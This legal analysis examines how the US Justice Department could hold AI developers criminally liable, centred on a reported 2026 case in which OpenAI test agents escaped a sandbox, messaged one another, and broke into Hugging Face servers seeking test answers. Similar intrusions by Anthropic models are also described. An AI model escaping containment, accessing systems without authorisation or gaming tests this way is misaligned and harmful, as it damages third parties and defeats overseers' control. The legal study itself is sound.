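# The US Department of Justice and AI Developers: Legal Tools and the Gaps in Federal Oversight

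## The Justice Department's powers over companies

The United States Department of Justice enforces federal criminal law and represents the federal government in court. The Attorney General heads the department, and Todd Blanche has held that office since August 2026. Congress created the department in 1870. Some of the laws the department uses against companies are about as old, including the False Claims Act (1863), which covers fraud against the government, and the Sherman Act (1890), which covers monopolies and price fixing.

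Congress has passed no law that makes the department a regulator of artificial intelligence (AI). The department can still enforce general federal laws against AI developers, the companies that train AI models, as it does against banks and drug makers. It is illegal for any company to mislead investors, knowingly overcharge a federal agency, fix prices with a rival or ship restricted technology abroad. It is harder to say how much oversight of AI these general powers can provide, and the answer depends first on how the department operates.

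### The parts that deal with AI companies

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the department, does much of the investigative work. The President appoints 93 US attorneys, who run offices around the country and bring most federal prosecutions. The office for the Northern District of California covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

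Specialist divisions in Washington work alongside those offices. The Criminal Division leads on computer crime, among other areas. The National Security Division handles espionage, sanctions and export controls. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one such case, an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China. The Antitrust Division polices mergers, monopolies and cartels. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that also protects consumers.

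The Civil Division defends the government against lawsuits and also files its own. In 2025 it gained an Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch, which sues companies and states. *DOJ's New Affirmative Litigation Branch* (Schwei, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the branch a new "power center" and expects it to bring politically charged lawsuits. The Civil Rights Division enforces the laws against discrimination. *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, the Department of Justice's summary of its work from 2021 to 2025, says that "discrimination using AI is still discrimination". The division began working on algorithms early. In 2022 the department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that the software choosing who saw housing advertisements relied partly on traits such as race and sex.

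The newest division is the National Fraud Enforcement Division, created on 7 April 2026 (Department of Justice, *Select Publications*). Its responsibilities are not yet clearly separated from those of the older divisions. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn warned in Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't* that overlapping mandates could lead to parallel investigations, with prosecutors taking different views of the same conduct. An AI developer could face this problem because a false claim about a product's safety could interest several of these offices at once.

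All of these powers depend on a shrunken staff. Durkin Richer (2026), in *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce in first speech*, reported for the Associated Press that mass firings and resignations had depleted the department's workforce by the time Blanche took over. The powers are less useful with fewer people to enforce them, and AI cases need people with scarce technical skills.

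### How a case proceeds

A case usually begins with someone outside the department. An employee reports a falsified test result, a customer complains, or a company discloses its own breach. Other agencies also refer cases. The FTC, for example, refers many of the cases in which it seeks civil penalties.

FBI agents need stronger grounds to open more intrusive inquiries. Under guidelines that Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008, they may open an "assessment" without evidence of any particular crime. At that stage they can do little more than read public material, search government records and interview people who agree to talk. A preliminary investigation requires an allegation or some information that a crime may have occurred. A full investigation requires an "articulable factual basis", meaning facts that an agent could write down and defend.

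In criminal cases, prosecutors compel companies to provide evidence mainly through grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret, hear the prosecutor's evidence and decide whether to bring charges. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name and need neither a judge's prior approval nor probable cause (a reasonable basis in fact for believing that a crime took place). The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a company challenging a subpoena as irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will bear on the investigation. A company also cannot refuse because the documents would incriminate it, since the privilege against self-incrimination protects people and not corporations. An AI developer under investigation could therefore have to hand over safety test results, incident logs, staff messages and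 records of how it trained a model. It could withhold little besides confidential legal advice.

A search warrant lets agents take the evidence themselves, which matters when they fear that someone will destroy it. It is harder to get because a judge must find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place, and the warrant must describe what the agents may seize.

In some civil investigations, the Justice Department can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give sworn testimony before the department has filed suit. Congress has granted this power only under particular statutes, including the antitrust laws and the False Claims Act. Where a statute does not provide it, the department must rely on voluntary cooperation or sue first and obtain evidence through discovery.

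These tools are strong, but the department can use them only to obtain material that already exists or information that people already have. It can subpoena the results of a safety test that a developer ran, but it cannot use a subpoena to make the developer run one. Grand jury evidence is also secret by law, and prosecutors generally need a court order to share it even with the department's own civil lawyers for use in a civil suit. There are exceptions, including some for threats to national security. Still, prosecutors could learn something troubling about a model in a grand jury investigation and have no simple way to share it with the government's technical experts, let alone the public.

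The department then decides whether to charge or sue. For a felony, prosecutors normally ask the grand jury for an indictment, which requires at least 12 jurors to find probable cause. The department's manual sets a higher standard for prosecutors, who should expect to have enough admissible evidence to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and win a conviction. When the suspect is a company, they also consider its cooperation and its compliance program, meaning its internal measures for obeying the law. A civil suit needs no grand jury, and the department wins if it shows that its account is more likely true than not.

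Few large companies let a criminal case go to trial. Some plead guilty, and others sign a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company pays, reforms and cooperates. Civil cases often end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce.

The penalties and remedies the department can seek depend on whether a case is criminal or civil. A company cannot go to prison, although its employees can. For most felonies, the fine can reach $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater, and the court may put the company on probation for up to five years and order changes to its controls. In a civil case, the department may win damages, penalties or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the Meta suit, the civil penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum.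 The settlement's other terms mattered more, because they required Meta to build a new system for delivering housing advertisements and let an independent reviewer check that it worked.

### Prosecutors and regulators

That last arrangement resembles regulation, but it applied to one company and one kind of advertisement, and only after the department had alleged a breach. A regulator can impose such duties on a whole industry before anything has gone wrong.

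Congress gives regulators three powers for this purpose. They can write binding rules, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. They can require a license or approval before a product reaches the market, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies a new type of aircraft. They can also inspect companies routinely, without suspecting a violation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps its own inspectors at every working nuclear power plant.

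The department cannot set safety standards for AI models, delay their release, or make routine inspections of laboratories. It does have similar powers in a few other fields. For example, drug makers that handle controlled substances must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which is part of the department and can inspect their premises. A department of prosecutors can therefore also supervise companies in advance, but Congress has not assigned it that task for AI.

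The two roles overlap in grand jury investigations. A grand jury does not need firm evidence of a crime to begin, and the Supreme Court has accepted that it may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An aggressive prosecutor could in theory use a grand jury to examine a developer's records on thin suspicion. But the inquiry would still have to concern a possible federal crime. If a developer releases a dangerous model without breaking any existing law, the grand jury cannot bring charges, even if the records are alarming.

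Prosecutors influence even companies that they never charge. They publish policies on how they will treat corporate suspects, and company lawyers read these policies closely. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced such guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A company that ignores the guidance does not break the law by doing so, but it will be in a worse position if prosecutors investigate it for something else.

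### The department's AI policy from 2024 to 2026

The December guidance has a forerunner from the previous administration. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, gave a speech at Oxford on the promise and dangers of AI, and launched the Justice AI Initiative, a series of meetings with companies, academics, civil society groups and security officials. She told prosecutors to seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. According to the Department of Justice summary, prosecutors also had to consider how well a company managed its AI risks when they judged its compliance program. These were policies on how to use existing law, so they didn't need a vote in Congress, and a new administration could drop them without one.

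Under President Trump, the first big step was aimed at the states instead. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and objected to a patchwork of 50 state regimes. On 9 January 2026 Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, carried out one of its instructions by creating the AI Litigation Task Force. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gave the group the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy. It was to argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are displaced by federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. The memo did not address misconduct by AI companies. The Attorney General or a designee would chair the task force, with the Associate Attorney General as vice chair and members from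 the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's leadership offices.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, the order is number 14434 and applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the federal term also covers systems such as customer service chatbots. The change has little legal effect for now because existing statutes keep their wording, as the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted. That could change if Congress takes up a new definition, which the President's science adviser had 60 days to draft, according to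 Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate AI policy across the government. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. Its first act was to commission a study of AI risk from the President's science council, according to *White House’s AI task force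 gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the topic closest to developers' own conduct.

The department's own Super Intelligence Task Force is a separate body. Blanche set it out in an internal memo of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serve as the main link to Clayton's group, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reports that it will also set priorities and write internal rules for prosecuting AI crimes. The department gave no figures for the task force's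 staff or budget.

The January task force sues states over their AI laws, while the November task force coordinates action against people and companies that misuse AI. The two are easy to confuse, and the confusion will probably get worse because Blanche's memo has the new task force absorb the old one, as Stanciuc reported. Woodward's office, which held the vice chair of the first, now helps lead the combined body. The same officials will be trying to remove state rules on AI companies and deciding how hard to pursue those companies under federal law.

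It is uncertain how much of that pursuit will fall on developers. The department's announcement, relayed in J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists its targets as foreign states and the actors they sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". Those are mostly people who use AI to do harm, and a developer fits the list only if it has broken the law itself. Weiss went somewhat further and spoke of a responsibility to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". Federal law contains no general requirement that AI behave as intended, so prosecutors who want to act on that responsibility will have to find an offense that covers the company's conduct.

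## Criminal liability for what an AI system does

Most federal crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An AI system can carry out the forbidden act, for example by breaking into another company's computers, but the law does not recognize it as having a state of mind. Prosecutors who want to charge its developer must therefore look for that state of mind among the people who work there.

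### How a company becomes guilty of a crime

A company, like an AI system, has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' states of mind to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose traffic managers had given illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Under the rule that grew out of the case, a company is guilty when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if senior managers didn't know. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court held the company responsible for a purchasing agent who had threatened a supplier against his managers' instructions.

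The *New York Central* rule requires an employee to have committed the crime, including its mental part. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on its own, cannot do that, even though it works for the company and its work benefits the company. Despite its name, an AI agent is also not an agent in the legal sense under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it.

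Criminal law applies readily to people who deliberately use an AI system to commit a crime. An engineer who orders a model to break into a rival's servers commits a crime, and the employer probably does too. Under a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), anyone who willfully causes a criminal act is punishable as though they had done it directly. Liability is harder to determine when nobody ordered the act.

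Prosecutors can use the theory of collective knowledge to argue that a company knew more than any one employee admits. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, using several smaller checks each time, and the bank had not reported them as the law required. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge, though the jury still had to find that the bank had acted willfully. Other courts have resisted the theory. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington, DC rejected it in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, because it could make a company liable when no single employee knew enough to be at fault.

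The other is willful blindness, which courts often accept in place of knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case about a company that copied a deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Under that definition, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough, because a reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, but doesn't deliberately avoid learning the facts. A developer that runs too few safety tests may be careless or reckless, but a manager who suspects that a model is attacking outside computers and tells staff to stop reading the logs is much closer to willful blindness.

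### What the computer fraud statute requires

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers any "protected computer", a term that includes every computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. Almost any machine connected to the internet qualifies. The law applies to companies as well as people. These are the offenses most relevant to an AI developer:

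| Provision of section 1030 | State of mind about the access | What else prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intent | The defendant obtained information | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| (a)(4) | Knowledge, plus intent to defraud | The access furthered the fraud and yielded something of value | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | None, but the defendant must knowingly send a program, code or command | Intentional damage | 10 years |
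| (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Reckless damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intent | Damage and loss, with no state of mind required for either | 1 year |

The longer terms for intentional and reckless damage apply only if the offense caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum sentence is one year. The more serious cases under (a)(2) include those where the defendant acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000.

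Suppose a hacker breaks into a hospital's network to look around and accidentally crashes it. If the hacker knew that a crash was a serious risk, the reckless damage offense applies. If the hacker had no idea, the lesser offense in (a)(5)(C) still applies. Both offenses require that the hacker meant to get in, so someone who never meant to enter the network has committed neither, however reckless that person was about what might happen.

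Congress deliberately raised the required state of mind for access from knowledge to intent when it rewrote the law in 1986. A Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access, and that an intentional act must be the person's "conscious objective". This could also limit prosecutors' use of willful blindness, because willful blindness is a substitute for knowledge and the access offenses require more than knowledge.

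In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order does not change the elements of the offense. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that the order also covers people who employ AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. Those people already have the required intent, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent in a case where a developer had lost control of its own model.

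### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and were apparently looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

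No court has decided whether anyone committed a crime, but the public evidence can be compared with each element of the CFAA offenses. Most of the elements are easy to meet.

Hugging Face's servers are protected computers because the company serves customers across the country and abroad. The agents also had no permission to access them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and used other people's login credentials. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organization's systems would certainly have committed a crime.

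The agents also obtained information by downloading four private code repositories, production credentials and some private data. That would be enough for the basic offense in (a)(2), since prosecutors would not have to prove any damage.

Damage is less certain. The statute defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and copying a file does not obviously impair the file. But the agents also set up their own privileged processes on Hugging Face's systems and altered a private code repository, although the alteration never reached the live service. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told readers the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That would count against a charge of intentional damage but matter less for reckless damage. Loss is separate from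 damage and includes the victim's costs of investigating and restoring its systems, and those costs very probably passed $5,000.

The remaining element, intentional access, is harder to prove. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also published some of the text that the models generated while working, including the words "This is arguably unauthorized" in a passage about the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had written that during a break-in, prosecutors would have strong evidence of a guilty mind. Because a model wrote it, it proves only what a person reading the logs at the time could have learned.

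So the case depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and when. OpenAI's technical report gives a fairly detailed account:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have, and saw agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
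- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, removed credentials and blocked the known routes.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- On 19 July, new alerts prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. On 20 July staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company.

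OpenAI added that the leaders who handled the July response had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another. It conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

A prosecutor could make a reasonable argument for recklessness from these facts. Staff knew before 7 July that agents in this kind of test had defeated internal controls, and they restarted the tests after repairs that failed within about a day. The prosecutor could strengthen the argument by using collective knowledge to combine what the May team saw with what the July responders found, but the company would still have known only that agents had escaped before and might escape again. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, or knew during the break-in that they were inside it. The evidence of willful blindness is also thin, because the responders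 investigated, made repairs and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

Some evidence would change this assessment. The most damaging would be messages from 11 to 13 July showing that an engineer watched the agents enter Hugging Face and chose to let them continue. Prosecutors could then argue that the engineer had adopted the break-in as a deliberate part of the test. Instructions encouraging the agents to get answers from any source, including other companies' private systems, would also point towards intent. An order to ignore alerts or stop collecting logs, given by someone who suspected that the agents were attacking another company, would support a finding of willful blindness. A risk assessment predicting that agents might attack outside companies would be weaker evidence, because it would show that staff knew of the risk, not that they intended an attack.

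### How lawyers have read the case

Cohen and colleagues make the fullest argument for liability. They suggest that a developer could commit the offense of recklessly causing damage by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he said he had not meant to cause damage. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a civil CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly harmed a customer's car.

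Both cases help a prosecutor when the damage was unintended, but not when the access was also unintended. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. OpenAI, by contrast, built a sandbox to keep its agents away from outside computers. The sandbox was inadequate, but it is evidence that OpenAI did not intend the access, and the reckless damage offense also requires intentional access.

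Critics of OpenAI can argue that the escape was foreseeable. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, cites a May 2026 paper on ExploitGym by researchers at several companies and universities, including OpenAI. In the paper's tests, an earlier OpenAI model captured 210 of the hidden answers, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 by exploiting flaws it hadn't been assigned. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate sandbox escape a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Prosecutors would want to know when staff first learned of that escape. Still, exploiting an unassigned flaw in a test is different from attacking a real company, and foreseeability mainly helps to show recklessness or negligence.

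Other lawyers doubt that the statute fits, and on the evidence published so far, they have the better argument. An article on Mondaq, a legal website, notes that the CFAA requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended the hack. The London firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the acts would probably violate the CFAA if a person had done them, but that the law may not cover releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. The department seems closer to the doubters' position, since its December 2026 memo says that unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

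The incidents that Anthropic disclosed from 30 July raise a slightly different problem. Several of its Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations during hacking tests, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. Unlike OpenAI's models, the Claude models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the first three organizations had not noticed the intrusions.

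The models cannot be guilty of a crime, but what they were told is evidence of what the staff believed. People who tell a model that its targets are simulated probably believe it themselves, and a person who honestly believes a computer is part of a test does not intend to enter it without permission. Anthropic's mistake in setting up the tests looks like negligence, which the CFAA does not punish. That conclusion would change if someone had noticed the open connection and left the tests running. OpenAI's isolation was stronger, but its staff had more warning that it could fail, so the evidence of recklessness against OpenAI is probably better.

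### Investigations so far

No federal criminal investigation of OpenAI over the break-in appears to have been reported by early December 2026. One could still exist, because grand juries work in secret. Above the Law reported that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the suspicious activity. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The known inquiries come from Congress and the states. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Fifteen state attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under state consumer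 protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). The Delaware Department of Justice, which is a state agency, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI also faces civil suits, including one by California. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the plaintiffs in another suit argue that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which the company rejects. A civil court could accept that principle under ordinary negligence law, but it would not be enough for a criminal conviction under the CFAA, because prosecutors must show that a person had the required intent. The CFAA's civil provision also requires a violation of the statute, and it expressly bars claims for negligently designed software.

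### Crimes that users commit with a model

A developer may also face questions about its criminal liability when customers use its model to write malicious software or defraud people. In these cases the customer has the criminal intent, and prosecutors must decide whether the developer helped. To convict the developer of aiding and abetting, they generally have to prove that it intended the crime to succeed, and its knowledge that some customers are criminals is usually not enough.

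Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, illustrates the difference with two older cases. Backpage, a classified advertising site, made much of its money from prostitution ads. Its staff rewrote ads to hide what was for sale and coached advertisers on evading the site's own rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx had shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from the government. The department indicted the company in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended the crimes.

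A general-purpose AI model has many lawful uses, so its developer will usually look more like FedEx. A company that trains a model on stolen passwords and advertises it to fraudsters will look more like Backpage. The hardest cases to predict are those in which a developer learns that a customer is running a scam but keeps serving the account because it pays well. Each warning the developer receives makes innocent explanations less believable, but prosecutors still need evidence that it was helping the scam on purpose.

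### Crimes that need no intent

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by creating an offense that does not depend on intent, as it has done for food and drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore food warehouse. Park knew of earlier problems and had left them to subordinates. Prosecutors had to show that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, but not that he intended to break the law or took part in the violation himself. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

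Park's fine was only $250, but courts can also jail people under the rule. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

If a similar law covered AI, prosecutors in a case like Hugging Face could ask which executive had the authority to stop the tests or fix the sandbox, without having to prove that the executive wanted a break-in. But no such offense exists for AI, and courts cannot simply extend *Park* to it, because *Park* relied on the food and drug statute. That statute forbids companies from shipping contaminated food and makes violations a misdemeanor even without a guilty state of mind. Congress would first have to define a violation for AI, for example by setting a standard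 for isolating dangerous models during tests.

Such a law would give executives a strong reason to pay attention to safety. It would also punish some people for failures they did not know about, and might discourage companies from publishing accounts as frank as OpenAI's. Mishcon de Reya's suggested offense of reckless release would be a middle course, since prosecutors would have to show that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

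Even recklessness can be hard to prove against a manufacturer, as two state cases discussed by Just Security show. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel tank fire in a Pinto, a car with a known design problem, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

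### How large the fine could be

If prosecutors convicted a developer of a felony, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d) could raise the maximum fine far above the usual $500,000, because it allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. For example, if an AI agent's break-in cost its victims $40 million (a hypothetical figure), the maximum fine would be $80 million.

In a case like Hugging Face, prosecutors would have to base the calculation on the victims' losses rather than on gain, because OpenAI found that the agents' efforts had not improved their test scores at all. Prosecutors would also have to prove those losses to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that juries must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Bills for investigators and new equipment are fairly easy to prove, but the value of lost customers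 or copied code is much more open to dispute. A judge may also set the formula aside if working out the loss would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

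## How prosecutors judge a developer's safety controls

Even when prosecutors could convict a company, they can choose to close the case, sue in civil court, charge only the employees responsible, or offer the company a settlement. The department publishes the factors that guide this choice, including how hard the company tried to prevent the crime. Developers therefore have a reason to build good controls even where no law requires them, because a company with weak controls can expect harsher treatment if an employee breaks the law.

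### The charging factors

Under Section 9-28.300 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its own lawyers, prosecutors should weigh the seriousness of the offense, how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part, and the company's past record. They should also consider whether the company reported the crime, cooperated, and took remedial action. Some factors, such as the harm a conviction would do to innocent employees and shareholders, often favor leniency. The manual assigns no weights to these factors, so two prosecutors could reach different decisions on the same facts.

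A large AI developer could argue strongly that a conviction would harm people and businesses outside the company. Federal agencies can bar a convicted company from government contracts, and many other businesses may depend on the developer's models.

The factor closest to AI safety is the quality of the company's compliance program. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors examine the program as it stood at the time of the offense and again when they decide on charges. A company that improves its controls after a crime can therefore help its case, but it cannot erase the earlier weakness. Prosecutors ask three questions:

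- Is the program well designed? They check whether the company identified the risks of its own business and wrote policies to match.
- Does it have enough resources and power? A compliance officer with no budget, or no authority to stop a profitable project, counts for little.
- Does it work in practice? Prosecutors look at whether the company detected problems, investigated them and disciplined the people responsible.

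The department describes its more detailed questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula". According to Shearman & Sterling's *A Stark Warning from the DOJ to Consider AI Risks*, the answers affect the form of any enforcement action, the size of the penalty, and whether the company must accept a monitor or report regularly on its progress.

The Criminal Division added AI to these questions in September 2024, after Lisa Monaco told it to. Nicole Argentieri, who then led the division, said prosecutors would ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology and taken steps to reduce them. Her example, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*, was a company vulnerable to false approvals and documents generated by AI. The new questions also covered how a company monitored its AI and what standard of human decision-making it used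 to judge the results. They suited a bank or a drug maker that had bought an AI tool better than a company that makes the models, whose largest risks come from its own product.

### The memo of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Blanche sent a nine-page memo to every US attorney and the heads of the department's components, supplementing the manual and the 2024 questions. The memo is more detailed and covers developers explicitly. A footnote ties "Super Intelligence" to the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The fullest published account of the memo is Robinson's (2026) *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*.

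Blanche wrote in his first principle, "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." Handing a task to an AI system does not shield a company or its staff from liability, but prosecutors must still prove the required mental state. In a footnote, he reminds them that they can also bring civil suits under the False Claims Act.

Under the second principle, prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient, but most statutes do not treat that finding as proof of intent or any other element of a crime. Blanche notes a few exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run an anti-money-laundering program and makes willful failure to do so a crime in itself. Federal law has no such requirement for AI safety. A crime also does not prove that a company's program was bad, and prosecutors may give credit to a program that put suitable effort into AI risks but failed to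 prevent the crime.

Under the third principle, prosecutors apply the manual's three questions to AI. Smalley reports that they will consider how well a company's leaders appear to understand the risks. Companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track those risks and how managers learn about incidents.

The fourth principle, delegation, matters most for AI agents. Prosecutors should examine what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks of the task. Neither telling an agent to "follow the law" nor setting technical permissions, such as limits on which systems it can open, is enough on its own. OpenAI's agents got past such limits in July. In the Department of Justice announcement, Stephen Weiss of the task force encouraged companies to define their agents' authority, monitor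 them in real time and "welcome independent testing". Independent testing would be new for many companies, and it remains voluntary.

Under the fifth principle, on records, prosecutors should ask whether a company's files "permit a reliable account" of what instructions people gave, what they decided, what they were warned about, and what the AI system did. According to Robinson, the sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

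Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, the company providing a model does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers, with exceptions that vary between providers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it because they handle confidential information. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the customer kept other evidence. Robinson points out that nobody yet knows how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law. Developers are also affected as sellers, since customers may now want detailed logs from a service they chose partly because it kept none.

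A company's good records can help prosecutors convict it. For example, the logs and incident reports behind OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face break-in would be a prosecutor's best evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. A company that only wanted to avoid conviction might prefer to keep fewer records, and Blanche's questions are partly a way to discourage that.

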